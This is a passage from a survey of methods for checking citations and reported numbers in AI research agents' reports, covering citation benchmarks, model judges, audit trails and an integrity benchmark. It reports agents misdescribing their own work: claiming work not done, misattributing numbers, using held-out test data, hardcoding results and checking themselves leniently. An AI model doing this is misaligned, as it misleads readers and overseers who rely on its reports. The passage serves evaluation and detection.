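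The tool works only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. The tool could not determine the status of about 20 percent of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block bots. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model could do well by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

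### Checking references without links

Scientific papers usually cite by author, title and journal, so the checker has to search bibliographic databases. Fabricated references have appeared in published papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. It also cites a study by the company GPTZero, which found 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Three to five expert referees had reviewed each paper. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers.

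Human review is necessary because most flags are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on correct references and 14 types of faulty ones, such as a real paper listed with another paper's authors. The detection rate is the share of faulty references that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct references that it flags. The last column of the table below assumes that 2 percent of references are faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

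| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

For example, 1,000 references would include 20 faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 18 of them and about 151 of the 980 correct ones, so only about 18 of its 169 flags would be right. The combination in the last row does much better, but Kim and colleagues developed its database program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

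Database searches didn't lower GPT-5.1's false alarm rate, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database leaves out many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or if its details conflict with a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five available tools and found other causes of error, including mistakes in extracting the references from a document.

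GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41 to 76 percent on papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because the model treated unfamiliar papers as fake. This is a problem for research agents, since people often use them to find the latest work.

Checkers also use different definitions of a fabricated reference. A citation that gives the wrong conference for a real paper is a mistake, but a reader can still find the paper. Kim and colleagues found that the best-ranked checker changed depending on whether they counted these citations as fabricated.

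### Fetching the source and finding the passage

A checker can't judge whether a source supports a claim without the source's text. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, looked for 412 cited papers in open repositories and on the web. They found abstracts for 95 percent and full texts for 81 percent.

Studies differ in how they treat cited pages whose text they can't retrieve. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, couldn't retrieve about 15 percent of the pages listed by the systems they tested, and left those pages out of the calculations that needed the text. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked or paywalled page as a broken link. Rao and colleagues don't count a page as dead if it blocks automated requests, since nearly all such pages open in an ordinary browser. A paywalled paper that fully supports a claim could therefore lower a system's score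 in one study and have no effect on it in another.

Once the checker has the text, it has to find the part relevant to the claim. The DeepSciVerify system first gives a model the claim and the paper's abstract, and the model classifies the abstract as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or not containing enough information. The system fetches the full paper only in the last case. It then divides the text into chunks of 5,000 tokens, picks the two whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and has a second model judge them.

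Sadeghi and colleagues tested a citation-checking system on sentences in which scientists had cited other papers. The cited paper's abstract was enough to settle 67 percent of cases. The system's answers scored 86.7 percent against the dataset's labels, compared with 82.2 percent for GPT-4 with abstracts only. The test had just 91 items, so the difference is about four items.

When a language model chose the passages instead of the embedding search, the system became worse at telling supported claims from the rest, and its score on this task fell from 88.9 to 83.3 percent. Sadeghi and colleagues think the model chose passages that were on the right topic but weren't strong evidence.

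A checker that reads only the abstract may also approve a claim that is too general. For example, the abstract might say that the bacterium "improved growth under salt stress" when the results section reports this for only one of five varieties.

### How often citations support the claims

DeepTRACE audited public search engines and deep research agents as they were on August 27, 2025. Venkit and colleagues used 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, and the system made two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The citation grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the support grid marks which sources GPT-5 judged to support it, whether or not the statement cites them.

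Comparing the grids gives three measures:

- Citation accuracy is the share of ticks in the citation grid that also appear in the support grid.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of ticks in the support grid that also appear in the citation grid.
- The unsupported share is the share of relevant statements that have no tick anywhere in their row of the support grid.

This design separates statements with the wrong citation from statements that none of the listed sources supports. If Marek's paper supports a claim and is on the list, but the agent cites a different paper, citation accuracy falls while the claim still counts as supported.

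| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

Venkit and colleagues give a range of 40 to 80 percent for citation accuracy. Gemini's score is uncertain because it is 50.3 percent in their table and 40.3 percent in their text, but a You.com agent scored 39.3 percent, which is close to the low end of the range. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile, because more than half of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support. One possible explanation is that most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5, the judge, had marked irrelevant. Errors by GPT-5 could also explain it.

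The last column covers only the debate questions. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Many of the questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer that only lists reasons does what the user asked but still gives a misleading picture. GPT-5's agent could take opposite sides of the same debate depending on how the question was worded. A citation check wouldn't catch a one-sided answer, since every sentence in it can have a good source.

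*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) introduced another widely used measure, FACT, along with a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. FACT uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each statement and its linked page from a report and judge whether the page supports the statement. It then gives the accuracy, which is the share of these pairs that are supported, and the average number of supported citations per report. In the 2025 results, Perplexity's agent had an accuracy of 90.2 percent with 31 supported citations per report, and Gemini's had 81.4 percent with 111. These averages imply about 25 unsupported citations in a typical Gemini report and 3 or 4 in a Perplexity report. The Gemini report offers more evidence but takes much longer to check.

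FACT and DeepTRACE gave very different citation accuracy scores for the same products within a few months. Perplexity scored 90 percent on FACT and 58 percent on DeepTRACE, and Gemini scored 81 and 50 percent. The tests used different questions, judges and ways of splitting the text, and the companies may have changed their products in between. A citation accuracy of 80 percent therefore means little without the name of the test, and scores from different tests shouldn't go into one ranking.

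### Working links with unsupported facts

In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published separate results for three checks that people often merge: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the specific facts. They had 14 models write reports in answer to 130 questions. Eleven were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three had openly available weights. Seven of the commercial models are shown here:

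| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed the check on facts, though a reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would probably think the citations were excellent. The newer models in the table weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. All three companies have since released newer models.

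The strict fact check failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. The pairing rule described earlier may also have lowered the scores, because it tests a citation against every uncited sentence before it.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls and found that support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
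|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop from 2 to 150 tool calls was 42 percentage points, though more than 90 percent of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, given how much information agents lose when they summarise. But an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Nor does it show that agents should search less, because an agent that makes two tool calls will miss most of the literature.

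### How far to trust a model judge

All these support rates depend on a model's judgement, so it matters how often people agree with it.

Hirsch and colleagues' judge, GPT-5 mini, matched the graduate students' labels 76 percent of the time. Some matches happen by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 between the judge and the final labels, and 0.71 between the students. The judge was therefore somewhat less reliable than a person, though people also disagreed fairly often.

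Venkit and colleagues had annotators repeat 100 of GPT-5's judgements of whether a source supports a claim. The annotators' judgements correlated with GPT-5's at 0.62, which the paper calls moderate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but give no agreement rate. Du et al. report encouragingly close agreement between their methods and experts' judgements of report quality, but it is easier to agree on which report is better than on whether a page supports a particular sentence.

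Judges also make different kinds of errors. Sadeghi and colleagues gave four models 565 claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. GPT-5.4 was cautious, recognising only 62 percent of the supported claims and answering "not enough information" for another 33 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 81 percent, but it also marked as supported 34 percent of the claims whose abstracts gave too little information to judge. The older GPT-4 was the most balanced of the four.

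These errors can change a report's score considerably. Imagine a report with 100 citations, of which 70 support their claims and 30 don't give enough information. With the error rates above:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 would approve about 57 of the 70 good citations and 10 of the 30 bad ones, for a score of 67 percent.
- GPT-5.4 would approve about 43 of the good ones and at most 6 of the bad ones, for a score of 43 to 49 percent.

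Claude's score is close to the true 70 percent only because its errors cancel out, and it would still be wrong about 23 of the citations. A judge like this could estimate an agent's overall support rate well enough but still be unreliable for deciding which citations to fix.

### The measures, with an example

Suppose a report makes 20 claims that need support. It gives one citation for each of 16 claims, and the cited source supports the claim in 12 cases. An expert has also listed 10 key sources on the topic, and the report cites 4 of them.

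| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support among cited claims | 12 / 16 | 0.75 |
| Support among all claims | 12 / 20 | 0.60 |
| Source recall | 4 / 10 | 0.40 |
| Trustworthy coverage | 0.75 × 0.40 | 0.30 |

The first measure excludes the four uncited claims, so an agent could raise it to 1.00 by deleting the four bad citations and leaving the claims in place. The second measure is harder to manipulate this way because it would stay at 0.60.

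Source recall is the share of the key sources that the report cites, so it also depends on how well the agent searched. Chaganti calls this measure "citation recall", but Hirsch and colleagues use that term for the share of claims supported by their citations. In this example, one "citation recall" is 0.40 and the other is 0.60.

Trustworthy coverage, a measure Chaganti adopted from earlier work, is the support rate among cited claims multiplied by source recall, so a report must do well on both to score well. When Chaganti's small model saw only 400 characters of each source, its support rate was higher with the papers it had found than with the right ones, but its trustworthy coverage was lower (0.18 versus 0.23).

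Chaganti's results also show that counting uncited claims can greatly change the support rate. Even at the best setting for retrieved sources, where citations supported 58 percent of cited claims, 54 percent of all sentences had no citation. So only about 27 percent of all sentences had a citation that supported them, though some uncited sentences may not have needed one.

The combined score can be the same for reports with different problems. A report with support of 0.40 and recall of 0.75 would also score 0.30, but it would need better writing, while the report in the example needs a better search. The product also doesn't show whether the supported claims cite the key sources. In the example, the four key sources could be the ones cited for the four claims whose citations failed. Reporting all the measures is more useful than reporting only the product.

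### When the source is wrong

A report could score 1.00 on every measure so far and still be wrong, because none of them tests whether the sources are right. Huang and colleagues make this objection in *DeepFact*. A cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Citation checks also skip uncited claims, including conclusions that an agent draws from several papers.

Checking claims against the wider literature takes much more work, and it's hard to test whether a checker does it well. Such a test needs an answer key, which experts usually provide. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports on questions from their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8 percent of these right.

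The researchers had planted an error, such as a misread result or a missing qualification, in 120 of the 143 claims. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and only 23 claims had no planted error, so they must have missed at least 33 planted errors. They knew that the work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. A single claim can take hours to check, and each report had 40, so these misses don't show that specialists know little about their fields.

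Huang and colleagues therefore let the answer key change, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. Specialists label the claims and give their reasons. This is the first version of the key.
2. A checking agent labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the key only if the agent's is stronger.
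4. The agent receives its score against the revised key.

When the same specialists worked as auditors with three increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9 percent. The specialists didn't simply defer to the agents. Huang and colleagues report that the specialists corrected a mistake after seeing an agent's correct answer in 22.4 percent of cases, kept a correct answer when the agent was wrong in 13.3 percent, and were misled by the agent in 2.8 percent. Comparing two arguments seems to be easier than finding all the evidence alone.

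The checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and then searches for documents relevant to the claim, whether or not the report cites them. It summarises each document, asks follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out, and searches again if the evidence isn't sufficient. On 621 claims from 15 reports, it had these results:

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
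|---|---|---|
| Best older fact-checking method | 58.5% | not given |
| Best general research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| The same, checking claims in groups of ten | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | not given |

At these prices, checking all 200 claims in a report would cost about $232 if done one at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. Even with the more expensive GPT-4.1 version, about one in seven approved claims was unsupported according to the key.

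The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because DeepFact-Eval was one of the agents that helped revise the answer key. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit a key to an agent's way of reasoning, and they plan regular expert checks. This problem doesn't affect the rise from 60.8 to 90.9 percent, because the answers to the hidden claims were fixed in advance.

They also tested the agent on datasets it hadn't helped to make. It agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After re-examining the disagreements, they estimated its true accuracy at 94.7 percent. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but this correction could only raise the score, because they didn't re-examine the cases where the agent and the label agreed, and in some of those both might have been wrong.

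Excluding the planted errors, 27 percent of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The researchers had chosen important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports may be lower. The method can't settle a question that published studies haven't addressed or have answered differently. Such a question needs a new experiment.

### An audit trail for each claim

The checks described so far start with a finished report, so the checker has to work out which passage the agent relied on. Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent record this while it works, in a form that software can search. They consider a report auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the record and the cited sources.

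The record is a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. Each point is a source, a step of reasoning or a claim. A source point includes the excerpt the agent used and the retrieval time. A reasoning point includes the inference and the model that made it. The links show whether one point supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each "supports" link has a strength from 0 to 1.

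For the tomato report, the record for one claim might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bacterium raises dry weight in salty soil by 30 percent |
| Source A | Marek 2021, with the sentence that reports a 30 percent gain in forty greenhouse seedlings |
| Source B | A later field trial, with the sentence that reports no gain |
| Link from A | Supports, strength 0.9 |
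| Link from B | Contradicts |
| Reasoning | The agent preferred A because it used the same strain |

A reviewer can see within a minute that the report relies on the smaller trial, and can decide whether the agent's reason for doing so is good enough.

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for such records. The results below use the 20-claim report from earlier. They assume that every cited claim has a complete path to its source and that the sources contradict one another on five points, two of which the report mentions.

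| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 16 / 20 = 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 12 / 16 = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the contradictions between sources that the report mentions | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | Measured with people |

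The third measure, contradiction transparency, covers whether a report discloses disagreements between its sources, which the earlier measures do not. A report with perfect citations would still score zero if it hid every disagreement.

Rasheed and colleagues also address the likely objection that better models will make such records unnecessary. They reply that a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. That seems right, because a reader can't tell in advance which claims are correct. Another likely objection is that the records take too much effort. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automatic checks on a graph are fast and that tracing claims by hand afterwards can take more effort than writing the report. This is plausible for a report that many people will rely on, but less so for one that somebody reads once and discards.

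The proposal still depends on models at several points. If a model assigns the strength of each "supports" link, it can make the same errors as the judges described earlier. The reasoning an agent writes down may also not be what led to its conclusion. Someone has to find all the contradictions before calculating contradiction transparency, and the measure covers only sources the agent retrieved. If the agent's search missed the four larger trials, the record would show no conflict.

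Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a small constructed example and don't report a trial with real reviewers. The excerpts seem the most useful part to adopt first, because they take little storage and give readers the same advantages as direct quotations.

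## Checking results the agent produced itself

Readers need more than the finished paper to check results from the agent's own experiments. In the tomato example, only the log showed that the agent had pooled five trials instead of twelve. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing manuscripts, recommends linking every reported number to the run that produced it, including the run's code version, data and logs.

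AI reviewers often miss fabricated claims. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit called FabScore, which classed 21.2 percent of the claims in a set of AI-written papers as fabricated. AI reviewers overlooked 86.2 percent of the fabricated claims. Most of the fabricated results contradicted existing logs, so comparing the papers with the logs could have exposed them.

### Fifteen unpublished research problems

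The most detailed evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. They asked ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of them. The 15 follow-ups cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some require the agent to beat an existing method. About half are more exploratory, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. For example, one is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

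The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. Each agent received the conditions at the start and had internet access, powerful hardware and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the software relaunched it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, 135 in all. A submission had to meet three conditions:

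- Integrity: the paper describes the work truthfully, and its numbers match the logs.
- Completeness: the submission includes everything the instructions require.
- Sufficiency: the research meets the standard the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times. A submission passed a rubric item only if it passed in at least three gradings, and it met a condition only if it passed every item under that condition.

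None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Of the 21 that passed, one was also complete, but no submission fully met the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity | Integrity items passed | Research items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
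| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The grading is strict, since one failed item is enough to fail a paper. If a paper needed to pass only 90 percent of the integrity items, 31 papers would pass instead of 21. But all 31 come from the top three agents in the table, so the other six would still have no passing papers.

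The completeness and sufficiency results are harder to interpret than the integrity results. In 128 submissions, required files or records were inadequate. One requirement was a plan timestamped before the experiments, which a busy human laboratory might also forget. Another 83 submissions missed the scientific targets. Nobody had tried these projects before, so some targets may be out of reach, and there are no human attempts for comparison. Integrity is easier to judge because an agent can always report truthfully what it did, however hard the project is.

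### How the papers misdescribed the work

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven types. One paper can have several.

| Type of failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
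| The paper misreports the results of the method used for comparison | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results, which the paper presents as computed | 2 |

Obvious cheating was rare. *Beyond fabrication*, the follow-up study, examined the judge's verdicts item by item. Items on whether the paper matched the code failed 52 percent of the time, items on whether numbers could be traced failed 38 percent, and items on fixed results failed 1 percent.

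Many of the failures were nearly correct descriptions. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. Neither mistake would necessarily change the conclusion. Other failures were more serious. For example, one paper described part of a physical model that the final simulation never used.

### Agents checking their own work

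The agents had several chances to find these mistakes. To see why they didn't, Lee and colleagues examined the full records of 64 runs. Claude Opus 5 suggested possible problems, and three of the researchers checked each one. The runs came from all nine agents except GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. It treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The six exceptions were all among GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 runs. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the failure instead of trying another approach. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

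In the clearest example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at each of two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the launch script, it reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. A useful check would have compared the finished runs with the original plan.

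Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake. It searched its paper for formatting errors and leftover words such as "TBD", found none, and concluded that every check had passed. More than 300 steps later, it discovered that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. The search could not have found the missing rows because it only checked text that was already in the paper.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a system can also exploit a verifier it built itself. In the Fable example, the check failed without any attempt to exploit it, because the agent that forgot the experiments also wrote the test for them.

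Longer runs don't seem to improve integrity. Submissions that passed on integrity took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, mainly because the weaker agents ran for longer. Once *Beyond fabrication* accounted for the agent and the task, run time had no clear relationship with integrity.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number could be one that the agent invented. It could also be a misattributed number, a real value from the agent's files that the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* measured how common each is. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions and compared each one with the agent's files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 fell into three groups:

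| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support the number | 158 |
| The value is in the files but belongs to another result | 47 |
| The value is not in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper, and after correcting for this, the study estimated the misattributed share at 81 percent. Some of the six missing values came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them, so they weren't necessarily invented.

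These are some of the misattributed numbers:

| What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| An average error over three runs | A single run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The method used for comparison |
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

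Reporting the comparison method's score as the new method's could reverse a paper's conclusion and do as much harm as an invented number, but the remedy is different. *Beyond fabrication* recommends that agents save results under descriptive names and have software insert them into the paper, instead of retyping them. This would prevent many slips, though an agent could still insert the wrong result.

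The files also don't show why an agent made the mistake. An agent that reports a single run's result as an average could have done so by accident or deliberately chosen its best run.

The most obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported value. This is almost useless against misattribution, because a misattributed value does appear in the files. In the two samples, the test accepted 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Agents can produce thousands of result values, so even a made-up number will often match one of them. When the study created false numbers by changing the last digits of real ones, 88 percent still matched a value in the files.

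### A checker that looks at the context

*Beyond fabrication* describes a better test, a program that doesn't use a language model. It extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper, along with the nearby words. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption. It then searches the result files and logs for each number. The agent's prose doesn't count as evidence, since an agent could write a wrong number in its notes and copy it into the paper.

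The program puts each number through three tests.

**1. Value match.** The program looks for values that round to the reported number. If the paper gives a value v with d decimal places, an entry with value u matches when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For 0.8749, any value from 0.87485 to 0.87495 would match. The program also allows for percentages, so 8.04 percent matches 0.0804.

**2. Context score.** The program compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry, such as its label and file name. If C is the set of words from the paper and E is the set from the entry, the score is

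s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the tomato paper's context has the words "dry", "weight", "salty" and "soil", and an entry has seven words, including "dry" and "weight". They share two words and have nine distinct words in total, so the score is 2 / (√9 × √4) = 0.33. The highest score must be at least 0.12. Very long labels overlap with almost everything, and dividing by the total number of words reduces their advantage.

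**3. Decoy values.** A high score could be a coincidence if the files contain many similar numbers with similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.8749, the decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The real value has to score higher than every decoy.

If a number passes all three tests, the program certifies it.

One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits, which matched two entries in the agent's files. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", had the value 0.87487 and scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the program certified the number.

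Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting, a value the agent had chosen before training. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program did not certify the number. The annotators, who couldn't see the program's verdicts, agreed in both cases, labelling the first number as supported and the second as misattributed.

### What the checker's verdicts mean

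The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers. The annotators had found support for 78 of those 85, a precision of 92 percent (95 percent confidence interval 84 to 97 percent). A certified number is therefore probably a correct report of a result in the files.

The program's weakness is its low coverage. In the final test, on submissions the study had set aside, it certified only an estimated 23 percent of the numbers. The uncertified numbers are not necessarily false, since the annotators found support for 19 of the 31 in that test.

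In one group of 37 supported numbers that the program missed, the right entry narrowly failed the context test in 13 cases, often because the sentence contained several numbers. Another entry scored higher in 18 cases, and the decoys matched equally well in the other 6.

The context score and the decoys catch different errors. The context score provides most of the protection against misattribution, and adding the decoys did not improve precision on the labelled numbers. But without the decoys, the program would have certified 18.9 percent of deliberately false values, compared with 1.3 percent for the full program. The decoys would matter most with an agent that did invent its results.

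A language model can do the same job with different strengths. The study gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text and the three best-matching entries for each number. It recognised about 95 percent of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On the 129 numbers that the study hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, of which 51 were supported. Requiring both to accept a number is therefore a good way to certify it, although this leaves many numbers for a person to check.

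The study also ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's submissions. It certified an average of 76 percent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent of each other agent's. Since the program misses many supported numbers, these are minimum figures. Astra's average comes from only four papers.

Claude Opus 5.5's figure was only 14 percent, although the judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge's rubrics had only two or three items per paper on tracing numbers, and *Beyond fabrication* hypothesizes that the judge may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere. Some of the uncertified numbers did have support.

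### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded several systems, including itself, and gave itself the best results. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so its lead needs independent support.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts, scientists who read AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The rubrics covered 94 percent of the major weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83 percent of those. Since the test used only the scientists' criticisms, an overly harsh judge would also have done well. The questions were about the quality of the research, not its integrity, so the result doesn't show how many of the 114 integrity failures were correctly identified.

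For *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges reached the same verdict on 22 of the 30. The table gives the average share of integrity items that each judge failed:

| Agents | Submissions | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
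| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

When grading Anthropic's agents, Claude Opus 5.5 failed about half as many items as GPT-6 Astra did. It was proportionally even more lenient towards OpenAI's agents, so this is not clear evidence that it favours models from its own developer. The differences in leniency between the three groups were not statistically significant.

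Both judges and the checking program, which isn't tied to any agent's developer, ranked OpenAI's agents first by a wide margin. That lead is probably real. The number of papers that pass is much less certain. Each judge was fairly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation alone doesn't explain the gap between them. It's unclear which judge is more accurate, because no experts have settled the disagreements. Until experts settle them, any report that "114 of 135 failed" should name the judge.

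### Recording the evidence during the work

An agent can also record where its numbers come from while it works, as Rasheed and colleagues propose for claims in literature reports. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, describe a Google prototype that does so. Its governing rule is that every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence that supports it. The full paper, *ScientistOne* by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), uses an earlier name for the system and explains how it works:

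1. The system searches Semantic Scholar, reads up to 100 full papers and writes a research brief. The references in the final paper come from these searches, not from the model's memory.
2. Several agents develop solutions in parallel. A separate program scores each solution, and the scores go into a record that the agents can't change.
3. A writer agent drafts an account of the work in which every factual claim has a tag. The tag might point to a line in a log, a score or a cited paper.
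4. Software checks that the tagged evidence exists and that the main score is correct. A model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system revises the draft.
5. The system writes the paper from this draft. A claim verifier then checks each claim against its evidence again, since the rewriting may have introduced errors.

The final step removes the tags from the paper, so a reader who wants to follow them needs the system's files as well as the PDF.

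Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numbers and matched 627 of them, or 98 percent, to the log lines in their tags. The test is lenient, however. A number passes if it is within 5 percent of the logged value, so a reported 87.3 would pass against a logged 84. The test also compares only the numbers, so a number taken from the wrong experiment would still pass if the writer had tagged the line it came from. *Beyond fabrication* found that this kind of misattribution was the main problem.

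Meng and colleagues also audited the system and four others from the outside. Each system wrote 15 papers on problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers. The researchers reran the code, searched for the references, and used models to look for violations of the task rules and to compare each paper's method with its code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
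|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
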